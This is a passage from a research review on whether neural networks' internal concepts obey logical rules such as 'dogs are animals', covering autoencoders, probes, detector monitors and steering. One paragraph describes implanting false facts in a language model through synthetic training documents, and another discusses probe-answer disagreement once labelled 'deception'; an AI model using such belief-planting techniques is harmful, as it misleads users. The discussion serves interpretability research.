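The autoencoder in *Tree SAE* prevents violations by setting a child feature's activation to zero whenever its parent is inactive, so the rule can no longer serve as a test. *Tree SAE* also checks whether the parent's direction helps rebuild the child's concept. This check rejected a feature for times of day as the parent of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat", despite its perfect coverage.

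Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to get implication from geometry instead. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores an image for a list of named concepts and then picks a class from those scores alone. The usual score is the cosine between the image's vector and the concept's, which treats general and specific concepts alike. The new method uses hyperbolic space, where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, as the number of branches does in a tree. Each concept has a cone, which is wide for general concepts and narrow for specific ones. The activation is

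a = max(0, η − φ/ω)

where φ is the angle between the image and the cone's axis, ω is the angle from the axis to the cone's edge, and η is a cutoff. If the region that activates "dog" lies inside the region that activates "animal", every image that activates the first also activates the second.

Uyterlinde and colleagues describe the result as consistent by construction, but they found many violations in their own test. The table shows consistency (one minus the violation rate) for parent-child pairs from WordNet. SUN397 is a collection of scene photographs. HyCoCLIP is the hyperbolic model that the new method uses, and the CLIP model was trained on the same images and captions. The cutoffs for the cosine scores keep the average number of active concepts the same as for the cones.

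| Cutoff η | SUN397, cosine on CLIP | SUN397, cosine on HyCoCLIP | SUN397, cones on HyCoCLIP | ImageNet, cosine on CLIP | ImageNet, cones on HyCoCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 1.4 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| 1.3 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 1.2 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Consistency drops sharply at a lower cutoff, which allows fewer concepts to be active. If an image has a φ/ω of 1.1 for "dog" and 1.3 for "animal", both concepts are active at η = 1.5, but only "dog" is active at η = 1.2. Changing the cutoff alone creates this violation. Part of the decline would also occur by chance, because the parent concepts are active less often, and the study gives no baseline for this.

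Both HyCoCLIP columns are for the same model. At the loosest cutoff, changing the readout from cosines to cones cuts the violation rate from 56% to 16%. Consistency can also improve without hyperbolic geometry. A CLIP model with ordinary geometry, trained to respect hierarchies and using 20 times as much data, did better than the cone readout in four of the eight comparisons.

### Whether a silent feature means an incoherent model

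An autoencoder trained for sparsity should absorb "animal" into "dog" even if the model represents every dog as an animal. An "animal" feature that doesn't fire on dogs is therefore weak evidence that the model is incoherent. It may even be evidence of coherence, because absorption lowers the training loss only if the two directions reliably appear together. If the model often represented dogs without the "animal" direction, the merged feature would add that direction where it didn't belong and increase the reconstruction error.

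The violation rate depends heavily on how many features an autoencoder allows to be active. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, again using first letters. As the number of active features rose, the share of the child feature's firings in which the parent also fired went from 41% to 91% and then to 99%. A tester could therefore report a violation rate of 59% or 1% for the same model, depending on the autoencoder. At the lowest rate, the features fire on mixtures of unrelated things, so that rate isn't the most trustworthy. When a parent feature didn't fire in the Top-K autoencoders, it usually had a positive score, but other features scored higher and filled the limited number of active slots.

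Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, changed the sparsity rule to limit the number of active groups of features instead of single features. This also reduced absorption in GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, though it made reconstruction worse in GPT-2. Grandien and colleagues found much the same problems with all three image encoders and attribute them to how the autoencoders are trained.

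Mislabeling a feature can also produce what looks like absorption. Zhang, Lin and colleagues looked for the most selective feature that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with a given letter. Only 5% of these features matched their letter closely. The one for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to detect a "b" near the start of a word. In one autoencoder, the feature for "s" missed 682 tokens that start with "s", and 306 of them activated a feature for "st" that also fired on "estanding". Since "estanding" doesn't start with "s", the "st" feature isn't a special case of "starts with S", and its firing doesn't imply that the "s" feature should fire too.

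A violation could still reflect real incoherence. If a model failed to represent some breed of dog as an animal, the "animal" feature would also not fire. To distinguish this from absorption, the experiment on "short" suggests checking whether the specific feature's direction contains the general concept, and whether the model's answers depend on that part. If the direction doesn't contain the general concept, and a separately trained "animal" probe also gives a low reading, absorption can't explain the violation.

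## Do models keep part-whole rules, and do breaches reveal errors?

Part-whole rules have more exceptions than rules about kinds, but people can often see in a photograph whether a breach is an error. They can't check text this way, so research on language models has relied on the one part-whole rule that always holds: if a wheel is part of a car, the car isn't part of the wheel.

### Wheels and cars in language models

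Proietti and Lenci tested this rule on GPT-4 and two versions of Llama-2-7B, all released in 2023. They call it antisymmetry, but the formula they give,

P(x, y) → not P(y, x)

is usually called asymmetry. (Antisymmetry makes an exception if x and y are the same thing.) They didn't test whether models chain parts together, because such chains aren't always valid.

The pairs came from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, and from a psychology study in which people listed the features of objects. The researchers first asked a model "Is the wheel a part of the car?" If it answered correctly, they asked whether the car was a part of the wheel. They counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right. On ConceptNet, GPT-4 got 69% of the pairs right, or 66% when it judged statements instead of answering questions. The Llama models scored around chance or far below it, even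 though the prompt for the base version included two reversed pairs among its five worked examples.

These scores combine two kinds of failure. A model may reject an unfamiliar part at the first question, or it may say yes in both directions, and only the second breaks the rule. Unfamiliarity can't explain all the failures, because GPT-4 also failed on parts it had named itself. In a large sample of the parts it listed, 97.5% were correct, yet it passed the two-way test on only 81% of its own parts when the test used questions and 75% when it used statements.

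The Llama models did better when the researchers compared probabilities. The models gave correct sentences, such as "The wheel is a part of the car", a higher probability than the reversed versions about 75% of the time. As a baseline, the researchers used random pairs, such as a zebra and a table, where they expected about 50%. This baseline can't rule out that a model just gives higher probability to sentences that name the smaller object first. Such a model would also score about 50% on the random pairs, because their order is arbitrary, and might do well on the real pairs.

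Proietti and Lenci also looked for a "part of" direction in the vectors that the Llama models store for each token. They subtracted the vector for the whole from the vector for the part, averaged the differences, and checked whether a new pair pointed the same way. Between 69% and 73% of the real pairs did, but only 10% to 14% aligned with the average better than the best random pair. Directions computed for one class of objects worked much better within that class and hardly at all outside it. The table shows the average dot products:

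| Pairs tested | "Part of a vehicle" direction | "Part of a mammal" direction | "Part of a building" direction | "Part of a bird" direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 33 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Mammals | −2 | 34 | 4 | 9 |
| Buildings | −1 | 4 | 32 | −2 |
| Birds | −2 | 8 | 3 | 44 |

Even the large numbers on the diagonal may have little to do with parts. The 51 vehicle pairs used only seven vehicles, so many pairs shared a whole. "Wheel minus car" and "door minus car" both subtract the vector for "car", so they would point in similar directions even if the vectors for "wheel" and "door" had nothing in common. Proietti and Lenci likewise attribute much of the pattern to similarity between the wholes.

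They conclude that the models have a "quasi-semantic" competence, meaning that they can identify many parts but can only partly infer what follows from being a part. That seems fair for these very old models. The vector analysis supports a narrower conclusion, because it covered only stored token vectors. A model could still compute the relation in its middle layers, where Sakata and colleagues were later able to read which country a city belongs to.

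### Probes for arms and legs

The image test by Schwalbe and colleagues had a practical purpose, which was to find people that a pedestrian detector had missed. A detector draws boxes around people but doesn't report their limbs, so the researchers read the limbs from its activations:

1. They took two detectors trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. One was Mask R-CNN and the other was EfficientDet D1, which is about a third of the size. They left both unchanged.
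2. For each detector, they trained linear probes for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles. Each probe reads the activation at every position in one layer, which produces a map of where the body part seems to be. The training labels came from joints that people had marked in the photographs. An arm, for example, was a thick line from shoulder to elbow to wrist.
3. They enlarged these maps to the size of the photograph and merged them into one map of body parts. They made a second map for people by giving every pixel in a detector's box the confidence score of that box.
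4. They compared the two maps at each pixel, using fuzzy implication.

In one version, the alarm at a pixel is

alarm = a × (1 − b)

where a is the reading for "body part" and b is the reading for "person". If a is 0.8 and b is 0.1, the alarm is 0.72. To get one score for a photograph, the researchers averaged the alarm over every square of 33 by 33 pixels, about the height of a typical head, and took the highest average. This keeps a few stray pixels from setting off the alarm.

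Schwalbe and colleagues counted pixels and photographs rather than people, so their results don't show what share of missed people the monitor exposed. For single pixels, the AUC was between 0.83 and 0.85. A photograph counted as faulty if a missed person covered at least half of a square. The AUC for finding faulty photographs was only a little better than chance, at about 0.63 for Mask R-CNN and up to 0.70 for EfficientDet.

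In one of the study's main results, the monitor for EfficientDet could flag at least 98% of the faulty photographs while at least 60% of its alarms were correct. This is hardly better than flagging every photograph, because EfficientDet seems to have missed people in about 58% of them. That estimate comes from the monitor's best score on a measure that strongly favours catching every fault. The score was 0.993 in all six versions of the monitor, and flagging every photograph would score exactly that if about 58% were faulty. (The same calculation for Mask R-CNN gives 28%, which agrees with the 27.7% that the study reports.) A stricter setting was more useful, with at least 95% of alarms correct, although the monitor then caught only about a tenth of the faulty photographs.

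Some false alarms occurred because the probes' maps are much coarser than the photograph. When a map is enlarged, the area marked as an arm can extend past the edge of the person it belongs to.

The researchers also calibrated the probes, adjusting their outputs so that, for example, about 80% of pixels with a reading of 0.8 show the body part. This helped only slightly, raising EfficientDet's AUC from 0.689 to 0.696 in one version. Using graded readings instead of yes-or-no ones helped more, raising the F1 score (which combines precision with the share of faults caught) from 0.42 to 0.56 at the default cutoff. Calibration then raised it to 0.59.

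The rule held better in Mask R-CNN than in EfficientDet, with an average truth value of at least 0.991 compared with 0.975 to 0.988. Both results are close to 1 partly because most pixels show no body part, so the rule holds there automatically. Mask R-CNN's probes were also better, so they may explain part of the difference between the detectors. The overlap between the eye probe's map and the marked eyes was 0.44 for Mask R-CNN and 0.34 for EfficientDet, where 1 is a perfect match. For wrists, the figures were only 0.18 and 0.15.

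The most useful findings may have come from the worst cases. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, and Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small when an object in front seemed to cut a person in two. Developers can respond to such faults by adding similar photographs to the training data.

### Later monitors

Rule-based monitoring has since become one of several ways to check a detector while it runs. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes monitors that raise an alarm when an object flickers in and out of successive video frames and others that turn the highway code into logical rules.

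Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, again used body parts, but with trained part detectors instead of probes. One design used a separate network to find the parts, and another trained a single network to detect both people and parts. As a baseline, the researchers ran another person detector and raised an alarm when it found someone the original had missed. The table shows the results on 11,691 COCO photographs. Each cell gives the share of alarms that were correct, followed by the share of photographs with a missed person that the monitor flagged.

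| Type of detector | Second person detector | Separate part detector | One network for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 87%, 10% | 77%, 44% | 85%, 52% |
| YOLOX | 85%, 20% | 85%, 40% | 84%, 45% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 87%, 3% | 79%, 42% | 81%, 52% |

The second person detector probably did so poorly because it missed the same people as the first. A part detector makes different mistakes, so comparing it with a person detector reveals more errors. However, the tested detectors were trained on only 13,483 photographs and missed someone in 27% to 34% of the test photographs, so there were many errors to find.

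This is strong evidence that breaches can reveal errors, but only the design with one network tests whether a model's own outputs are consistent with each other. When the parts come from a separate network, a breach means that two models disagree, though each may be consistent on its own.

The reverse rule, that a detected person should have a visible body part, was much less useful for finding false detections. The single network flagged only 2% to 6% of the photographs with false detections. These photographs were also rarer, partly because training on people and parts together had cut their number by up to half.

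### When keeping the rule is the mistake

*SynDaCaTE* (2025) divides object recognition into two tasks, finding the parts in an image and inferring the wholes from them. The body-part monitors catch failures in the second task. Models can also report a part because they recognise the whole.

*MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 452 real photographs, each with one essential part removed, such as a kettle's spout or a bicycle's handlebar. Nine vision-language models, all released in 2026, had to say whether the part was visible. They correctly said it was not in only 40% to 70% of cases, compared with 98% for people. On the original photographs, they were right at least 94% of the time. Naming the part in the question wasn't the only cause of the errors, because models that listed everything they could see still included the missing part in 20% to 49% of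 the edited photographs.

These wrong answers would pass a consistency test, since a kettle with a spout obeys the rule that kettles have spouts. Even when the researchers told the models that an object detector had failed to find the part, between 44% and 85% of the wrong answers stayed wrong.

Luo and colleagues then probed a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to see whether its activations revealed missing parts more accurately than its answers did. From the second layer on, a linear probe separated edited photographs from originals with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.94. The model's immediate answers reached 0.82, and when it reasoned first, it recognised only 29% of the missing parts. The probe may have detected traces of the editing rather than the missing part, because it had learned to tell edited photographs from originals. Its higher score therefore does not establish that the model represents the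 absence and then ignores it. In a related test, a probe that read an area far from the missing part did just as well as one that read the area where the part had been.

Steering is also inconclusive. Adding the average difference in activations between edited and original photographs raised the share of missing parts the model recognised from 28% to 65%, but it also raised the share of intact parts the model called missing from 3% to 22%.

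### Checking a network against an ontology

A rule about heads and people is a small piece of an ontology, an explicit list of concepts and the relations between them. Lee and colleagues propose checking networks against whole ontologies. They call a system's choice of concepts and relations its "ontological commitment". This choice affects which inferences are easy. A system that groups dogs and cats as pets can readily predict that people will be nearby, but a zoological grouping wouldn't help it do that.

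A researcher can test whether a network follows a known relation by looking for a representation of it, or by checking whether a measure such as cosine similarity behaves as the relation should. Cosine similarity alone can't represent parts and wholes, because it is the same in both directions. Lee and colleagues note that there has been little work on richer relations.

In *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2024), Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues extracted a hierarchy of kinds from CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in the same vector space. They started with vectors for ten captions, such as "a photo of a cat", and repeatedly merged the closest groups until they had a tree. Each parent's vector was the average of its children's, and its name was the candidate word with the nearest vector. They then classified photographs by starting at the top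 of the tree and moving to the closest branch at each step. With the largest version of CLIP, this was 92% accurate, compared with 95% for matching photographs directly to the ten captions. Accuracy was about 46% with a smaller version that used plain class names as captions, where the tree first separated vehicles from other objects and then separated out "meat".

These trees are weak evidence that CLIP represents inclusion. The clustering method produces a tree from any set of vectors, even random ones. The candidate names also came from several relations in ConceptNet, including "part of" and "made of", so a parent's name may not refer to a more general kind of thing than its children. High accuracy shows only that the groups reflect similarity between the pictures.

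Keser and colleagues also tested CLIP against external hierarchies by adding parent names to each caption, as in "animal, pet, cat". Accuracy fell from 95% to 52% with parent names from WordNet and to 54% with names from GPT-4. They interpret this as a mismatch between CLIP's knowledge and the two ontologies, especially for technical terms such as "non-mammalian vertebrate". However, the unusual caption format may have caused the drop instead. A fair control would add equally long lists of names that CLIP handles well. Keser and colleagues report 92% accuracy for names from CLIP's own tree, but this is the same as the accuracy of classifying with the tree, so it is unclear whether they tested captions with those names.

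### Why photographs suit these tests

Body parts have locations, so the rule can be checked at each pixel, which makes it much more precise. Suppose a photograph shows two people and the detector finds only one. A rule about the whole photograph would be satisfied, because the photograph contains an arm and a person. The pixel rule is still broken, because the detector found no person where the second person's arm is.

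The rule's few exceptions, such as mannequins, are also easy to recognise. As with the classifiers that Platanios and colleagues studied, a breach proves only that at least one reading is wrong. Most importantly, anyone can look at the photograph to see whether the detector missed a person or the probe misclassified a branch as an arm.

Abstract concepts rarely have all of this. A signature is part of a contract, but an oral contract has none, and a text can mention both without being about a signed contract. With moral concepts, people may disagree about the rule as well as the case, so no check as simple as looking at a photograph can settle who is right.

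Mathematics meets some of the conditions. Every group has an identity element (an element that leaves the others unchanged), and a proof can settle a disputed case. But the location is missing, so a researcher would have to test the rule on statements about a particular group, as Gangloff did for membership.

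## How to tell a faulty probe from an incoherent model

In an invented example, a tester trains "dog" and "animal" probes on a vision-language model and runs them on photographs that each show a single object. The "dog" probe fires on 200 photographs, and on 50 of these the "animal" probe doesn't fire. Either a faulty probe or an incoherent model could explain this 25% violation rate, but further checks should give different results depending on which is at fault. Researchers have carried out most of these checks in some form.

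### Checking the rule and counting the errors

Some of the 50 may not be violations. Ten show plush dogs, which aren't animals, so the rule that dogs are animals doesn't hold for them if "dog" covers anything that looks like a dog. Excluding them leaves 190 photographs on which the "dog" probe fires, 40 of which are violations.

The remaining violations should be about as common as the probes' error rates predict if the probes are at fault, and more common if the model is incoherent. The tester labels the 190 photographs and finds 160 dogs and 30 objects such as mops and cushions. Twenty-four violations fall on the objects, where the "dog" probe seems to have misfired. The other 16 fall on dogs, which the tester considers separately to remove the effect of the base rate. If the "animal" probe misses 5% of animals in general, it should miss about 8 of the 160 dogs, with a standard deviation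 of 2.8. Sixteen is too many to put down to chance. But the probe may be worse at dogs than at other animals, perhaps because its training photographs included few dogs.

Sparse autoencoders have no known error rate, but a researcher can measure one on artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activations in which a child feature is set to zero whenever its parent is inactive, and at most one feature in a mutually exclusive set can be active. The activations follow these rules by construction, so any violation comes from the autoencoder.

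It would also help to run the checks on a model known to be incoherent, to see whether they detect the incoherence. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes how to implant false facts in a language model by training it on synthetic documents. The method works best when the documents agree with each other and state the false fact directly, while realism matters much less. A tester could use this method to teach a model that one breed of dog isn't an animal.

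### Changing the readout, layer and token position

If the probe is faulty, another readout may detect "animal" in the model's representations of the 16 dogs, but none should if the model doesn't represent them as animals. For example, Gangloff's truth probe detected an inclusion relation that concept vectors had missed.

The choice of layer matters because a model may not have worked out the relation in its early layers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), Villuri, Shaik and Doboli gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, sets of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. Probes for validity had an AUC of 0.50 to 0.60 in the first few layers but about 0.95 from layer 16 on, at both token positions tested. A violation at layer 4 would therefore have been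 weak evidence of what the model finally concluded.

Villuri and colleagues chose the probe's layer using one set of argument structures and tested the probe on another, so that they wouldn't pick a layer that just happened to work on the test structures. Anyone testing logical rules should likewise choose the layer before counting violations.

In the dog example, suppose the tester tries a retrained probe, a concept vector and a probe at a later layer. At least one detects "animal" in 5 of the 16 dogs, but all three miss the other 11. If each missed 10% of dogs independently, all three would miss the same dog only once in 1,000 dogs, or an average of 0.16 times in 160 dogs. The 11 misses must have a common cause, which could still be the training photographs, since all 11 dogs are in costumes.

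### Ruling out shortcuts

Probes trained on a simpler description of the input may break the rule in the same way. For text, the tester can train them on word counts instead of activations. For photographs, the tester can use activations from an untrained network. If those probes break the rule on the same photographs, the violations probably come from the appearance of the costumes, and the trained model needn't be incoherent. The tester can also train an "animal" probe on shuffled labels to measure how often a useless probe would break the rule.

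Villuri and colleagues used several such controls. Their probe's AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.76 for a measure of word overlap and 0.64 for a separate text encoder. The probe still reached about 0.90 when the valid and invalid conclusions used the same words in a different order. But when they let models write free answers, as most earlier studies had, ten visible features of the answer predicted its correctness at least as well as the probes did.

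Probes can also hide a violation by computing the missing relation themselves. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could predict the correct answer to arithmetic problems with over 90% accuracy, even though the model sometimes answered incorrectly. The paper's preferred explanation is that the probes refined partial information about the result, so their success doesn't show that the model had computed the full answer internally.

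Similarly, if many of the animals in an "animal" probe's training data are dogs, the probe could give weight to the "dog" direction. Dogs will then score high on "animal" even if the model has no general concept of an animal. Leaving dogs out of the training data prevents this, but then a low score on dogs might only mean that the probe generalises badly. To check for this, the tester can train another "animal" probe without horses and see whether it recognises horses as animals.

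### Steering one concept and reading another

If the model treats dogs as animals and not as cats, adding the "dog" direction to its activations should make it more likely to report that an object is an animal and less likely to report that it is a cat. If the model has lost the relation between dogs and animals, it should become more likely to report a dog but not an animal. Schouten and colleagues ran a similar test on truth. When they shifted a premise towards "false", the reading for its conclusion changed.

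The tester has to read "animal" at a later layer or from the output. At the layer where the "dog" vector is added, the "animal" probe's weighted sum changes by the dot product of the probe's weights and the added vector, as in Park and colleagues' steering experiment. That change is fixed in advance, so it doesn't show how the model uses the vectors. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) avoids this problem by steering a model while it translates a sentence, then feeding the translation back in without steering. It uses probes on the second run to check whether only the intended grammatical concept has changed.

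Few experiments have steered one concept and measured others that are logically related to it. The closest to the dog example is in *HiPACE*, where Zhang and colleagues steered Pythia-160m, a very small language model, with directions for families of WordNet concepts:

| Direction added at layer 6 | Median change in the parent category's score |
|---|---|
| Parent | +0.0523 |
| Child | +0.0523 |
| Parent, reversed | −0.0474 |
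| Random | −0.0003 |

The child concept affects the parent, as implication predicts. But the two effects are identical to four decimal places, so the child and parent directions may be nearly the same. The table also omits the parent's effect on the child. Without it, the result could reflect either a one-way implication from "apple" to "fruit" or a symmetric association between them. Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating the test after removing the part that the two directions share.

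*Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026), by Leckie, Todd and Foster, tests the link from category to member. The researchers asked models to list animals and steered them towards a category they weren't currently drawing from. In Gemma-2-9B, a vector for a label such as "water" made the next animal a member of that category up to 45% of the time. A vector averaged from the category's own animals reached 68%, which is less surprising because that vector directly promotes the animals' names. These results show that labels and members are connected, but a model could name a shark after being steered towards "water" without treating sharks as members of any category.

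Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured effects on several concepts at once. They used sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and steered Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B with the sparse autoencoder feature that best matched each value, such as "positive". Ideally, "positive" would rise, "negative" and "neutral" would fall, and tense would stay the same. They measured this with

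selectivity = (effect on the target) / (sum of effects on values of unrelated concepts)

The averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.84. With seven to nine unrelated values in the sum, a score of 0.25 means a typical side effect was about half as large as the intended effect. Yet most of the features had looked specific to one concept when the researchers used them only for detection. Interactions between features didn't cause the side effects, because steering with two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects.

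However, this experiment can't test mutual exclusion, because the probes divided a total probability of 1 among positive, neutral and negative. Raising one probability therefore had to lower at least one of the others. A test of exclusion would need a separate probe for each value.

Sakata and colleagues measured side effects by editing activations to move an input from one parent concept to another, then applying the same edit to an input belonging to a third. On Llama 3.1 8B, their method scored 0.56 for producing the intended change, but it made 21% of the correct answers about the third concept wrong. Random directions of the same length produced the intended change far less often.

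Random directions aren't a strong enough control for the dog example, since related concepts can move together without any logical rule. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model towards sadness also changed its belief that a story involved anger. Similarly, a "dog" vector might raise "leash" as much as "animal". *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) suggests a better control. It locates the part of a model's activations that determines whether the model extends a property of a category to a kind within it, and tests that part on pairs of similar categories where neither is a kind of the other.

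Adding a direction may even raise a model's agreement with everything. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) computed a direction from answers in which a model claimed or denied being conscious. Adding it to Llama-3.1-8B raised the model's credence in scientific claims by 22 points and in spiritual claims by 38, and a third of the replies never reached a final answer. The paper does not use these runs as evidence about the mechanism it studies. In the dog example, the tester can catch this problem by also checking whether steering with "dog" raises "vehicle".

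A negative result is also hard to interpret, because a vector that detects a concept may be poor at making the model express it. Gangloff compared concept vectors with the directions that most strongly make a model write the concepts' names. For mathematical concepts, the typical cosine was 0.01 to 0.02, so a concept vector would need 50 to 100 times the strength to promote the name as much as those directions do, and the text becomes garbled well before that. For emotions, the average cosine was 0.06 to 0.09. Before concluding that steering with "dog" doesn't affect "animal", the tester should therefore confirm that it makes the model report more dogs.

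*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that even a clean positive result from steering shows only that adding a vector changes the output, not that the model uses that vector as a variable in its ordinary calculations.

### Removing a constituent

Another kind of intervention removes a concept. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) trained classifiers on the outputs of image networks to recognise 18 invented classes, each a combination of a layout, a shape and a line style. A "dax", for example, is horizontal, oval and smooth, so being a dax implies being oval, much as being a dog implies being an animal.

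They tested five networks in four ways:

- **Grounding:** when one feature of the picture changes, the class label should change with it. The networks were right about 98% of the time.
- **Types:** a probe for "oval" trained on some classes should work on others. Accuracy was around 75% when the training data had one class per concept, and higher with more classes.
- **Modularity:** removing the information about layout should leave the probes for shape and line style working. The networks mostly passed.
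- **Causality:** removing layout should reduce the layout part of the class label to guesswork. Every network failed, because the class labels stayed much more accurate than guessing.

To remove a concept, Lovering and Pavlick found the direction that best separated its values and flattened the activations along it. Repeating this damaged all the concepts, including those they wanted to keep. They therefore couldn't tell whether the networks lacked the causal link or the removal method had failed.

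They also suggest that a network may represent "dax" as a unit alongside "oval" and use only "dax" to choose the label. They leave open whether the network would then also represent "oval" whenever it represents "dax", which is what an implication test checks.

In a follow-up, they compared the class label predicted directly at each layer with the label assembled from the probes for layout, shape and line style. The two methods had similar accuracy, but in most networks they made different mistakes until the final layer. That could mean the class doesn't depend on its constituents, or that both methods were guessing wherever the picture was unclear, in which case their errors would differ by chance.

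### Comparing the probes with the answers

An incoherent model should tend to break the rule in its answers too. If the probe is at fault, the model should call the costumed dogs animals.

In 2023, Liu, Casper and colleagues, in *Cognitive Dissonance*, studied why truth probes and answers disagree. They used GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are now very old, and three sets of questions. The probes were more accurate than the answers by between 0.7 and 20.6 percentage points, which some researchers had taken as a sign that models "lie". Liu and colleagues distinguished three types of disagreement:

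- **Confabulation:** the model gives a confident wrong answer while the probe is unsure.
- **"Deception":** the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong. The name comes from earlier work, and they don't claim that the models intended to deceive.
- **Heterogeneity:** the probe does better on some questions and the answers do better on others.

Most disagreements between the probe and the model's answers occurred where the probe or the model was unsure. Only one set of questions had many cases of "deception", and it also had many probe errors. A suitably weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities beat the probe alone in four of six tests, so each had information the other lacked. These results are a good reason to ignore small conflicts, such as a probe reading of 0.45 against an answer probability of 0.55.

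Villuri and colleagues later found a simpler cause. Their small model answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions about conclusions, although the probe could tell valid ones from invalid ones. Most of the invalid conclusions reversed the valid one, so the model was in effect accepting a statement and its opposite. It always scored "yes" above "no", but the margin was usually larger for valid conclusions (AUC 0.89). A single corrected cutoff for this margin, fitted on other argument structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

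When the answers carry no information, they use the probe and the margin to separate three cases:

| Probe | Yes–no margin | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| accurate | accurate | The answer cutoff is in the wrong place |
| accurate | near chance | The model has the information but its answer doesn't use it |
| near chance | near chance | No sign that the model has the information |

Contradictory answers alone don't show that a model is incoherent. The tester should compare the yes–no margins for "Is this a dog?" and "Is this an animal?" with the margins for photographs of other things. Free answers can also be hard to score. In a larger model, 113 of 1,200 contained neither "yes" nor "no".

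Disagreement between a probe and a model's answer can be a sign that the answer is wrong. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested whether eight models could keep track of which items in a prompt belong together. When a model answered wrongly, a probe still found the right item among four 47% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers scored each answer by the probe's confidence, making the score negative if the probe disagreed with the answer. This score separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.95.

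The tester should also check that the model knows the rule. *PotARCin* (2026) has models write a program for the rule behind an abstract puzzle, and counts a contradiction only if the program solves all the puzzle's examples. Models often broke rules that they had written down correctly. Here, the tester would ask the model whether all dogs are animals before asking about the photographs.

### When the relation holds in only one context

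Suppose the model agrees that all dogs are animals. It doesn't call any of the 24 mops and cushions a dog. It does call the 11 costumed dogs dogs, but denies that 9 of them are animals, and its yes–no margins agree. An untrained network doesn't show the same pattern. Adding the "dog" direction to photographs of empty chairs makes the model report both a dog and an animal, but on photographs of empty costumes it reports only a dog. The original 50 violations then have five explanations:

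| Photographs | Outcome of the checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The object is a plush dog | The rule doesn't apply |
| 24 | The object isn't a dog, and the model doesn't call it one | The "dog" probe is at fault |
| 5 | Another readout detects "animal" | The "animal" probe is at fault |
| 2 | Every readout misses "animal", but the model reports one | The readouts probably miss information that the model uses |
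| 9 | Every readout misses "animal", and the model denies it | The model is incoherent about dogs in costumes |

The last verdict is mixed. The probe isn't to blame for all 50 violations, but the model as a whole isn't incoherent, because it follows the relation for nearly all the other dogs and when someone asks about dogs in general.

Mixed results are common when researchers test models' answers. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten leading models of the time on 491 concepts. The models produced something that depended on a concept and then judged their own work. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they averaged 0.89 when they wrote one example of a concept but 0.60 when they listed several. Mistral Large scored 1.00 on a test of properties and −0.44 on non-examples. Single scores are rough, with standard errors of up to about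 0.2, but a model's consistency clearly depends on the task. In a medical test, the more consistent models were also more likely to repeat mistakes that doctors had identified.

*Seeking in Space* (2026) also found that the 17 vision-language models it tested obeyed some rules better than others. The larger ones almost never contradicted their own distance estimates when they compared two distances. Another test used pairs of questions that swapped the observer's position with the object the observer faced. The two answers should have been mirror images, but the commercial models broke this rule 10% to 37% of the time when they explored the scene themselves. On an ideal route through the scene, the overall violation rate of three of the best models fell below 2.5%, so their violations seem to have come more from missing the right views than from lacking the rule. Correct answers can't contradict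 each other, so it is true by definition that no violations occurred when all the answers were right. The paper gives this as its reason for calling inconsistency a symptom of error.

The next step would be to photograph the nine costumed dogs without their costumes, and some cats in costumes. If the model also classifies the costumed cats as non-animals, the problem is with its concept of an animal in a costume and has little to do with dogs.
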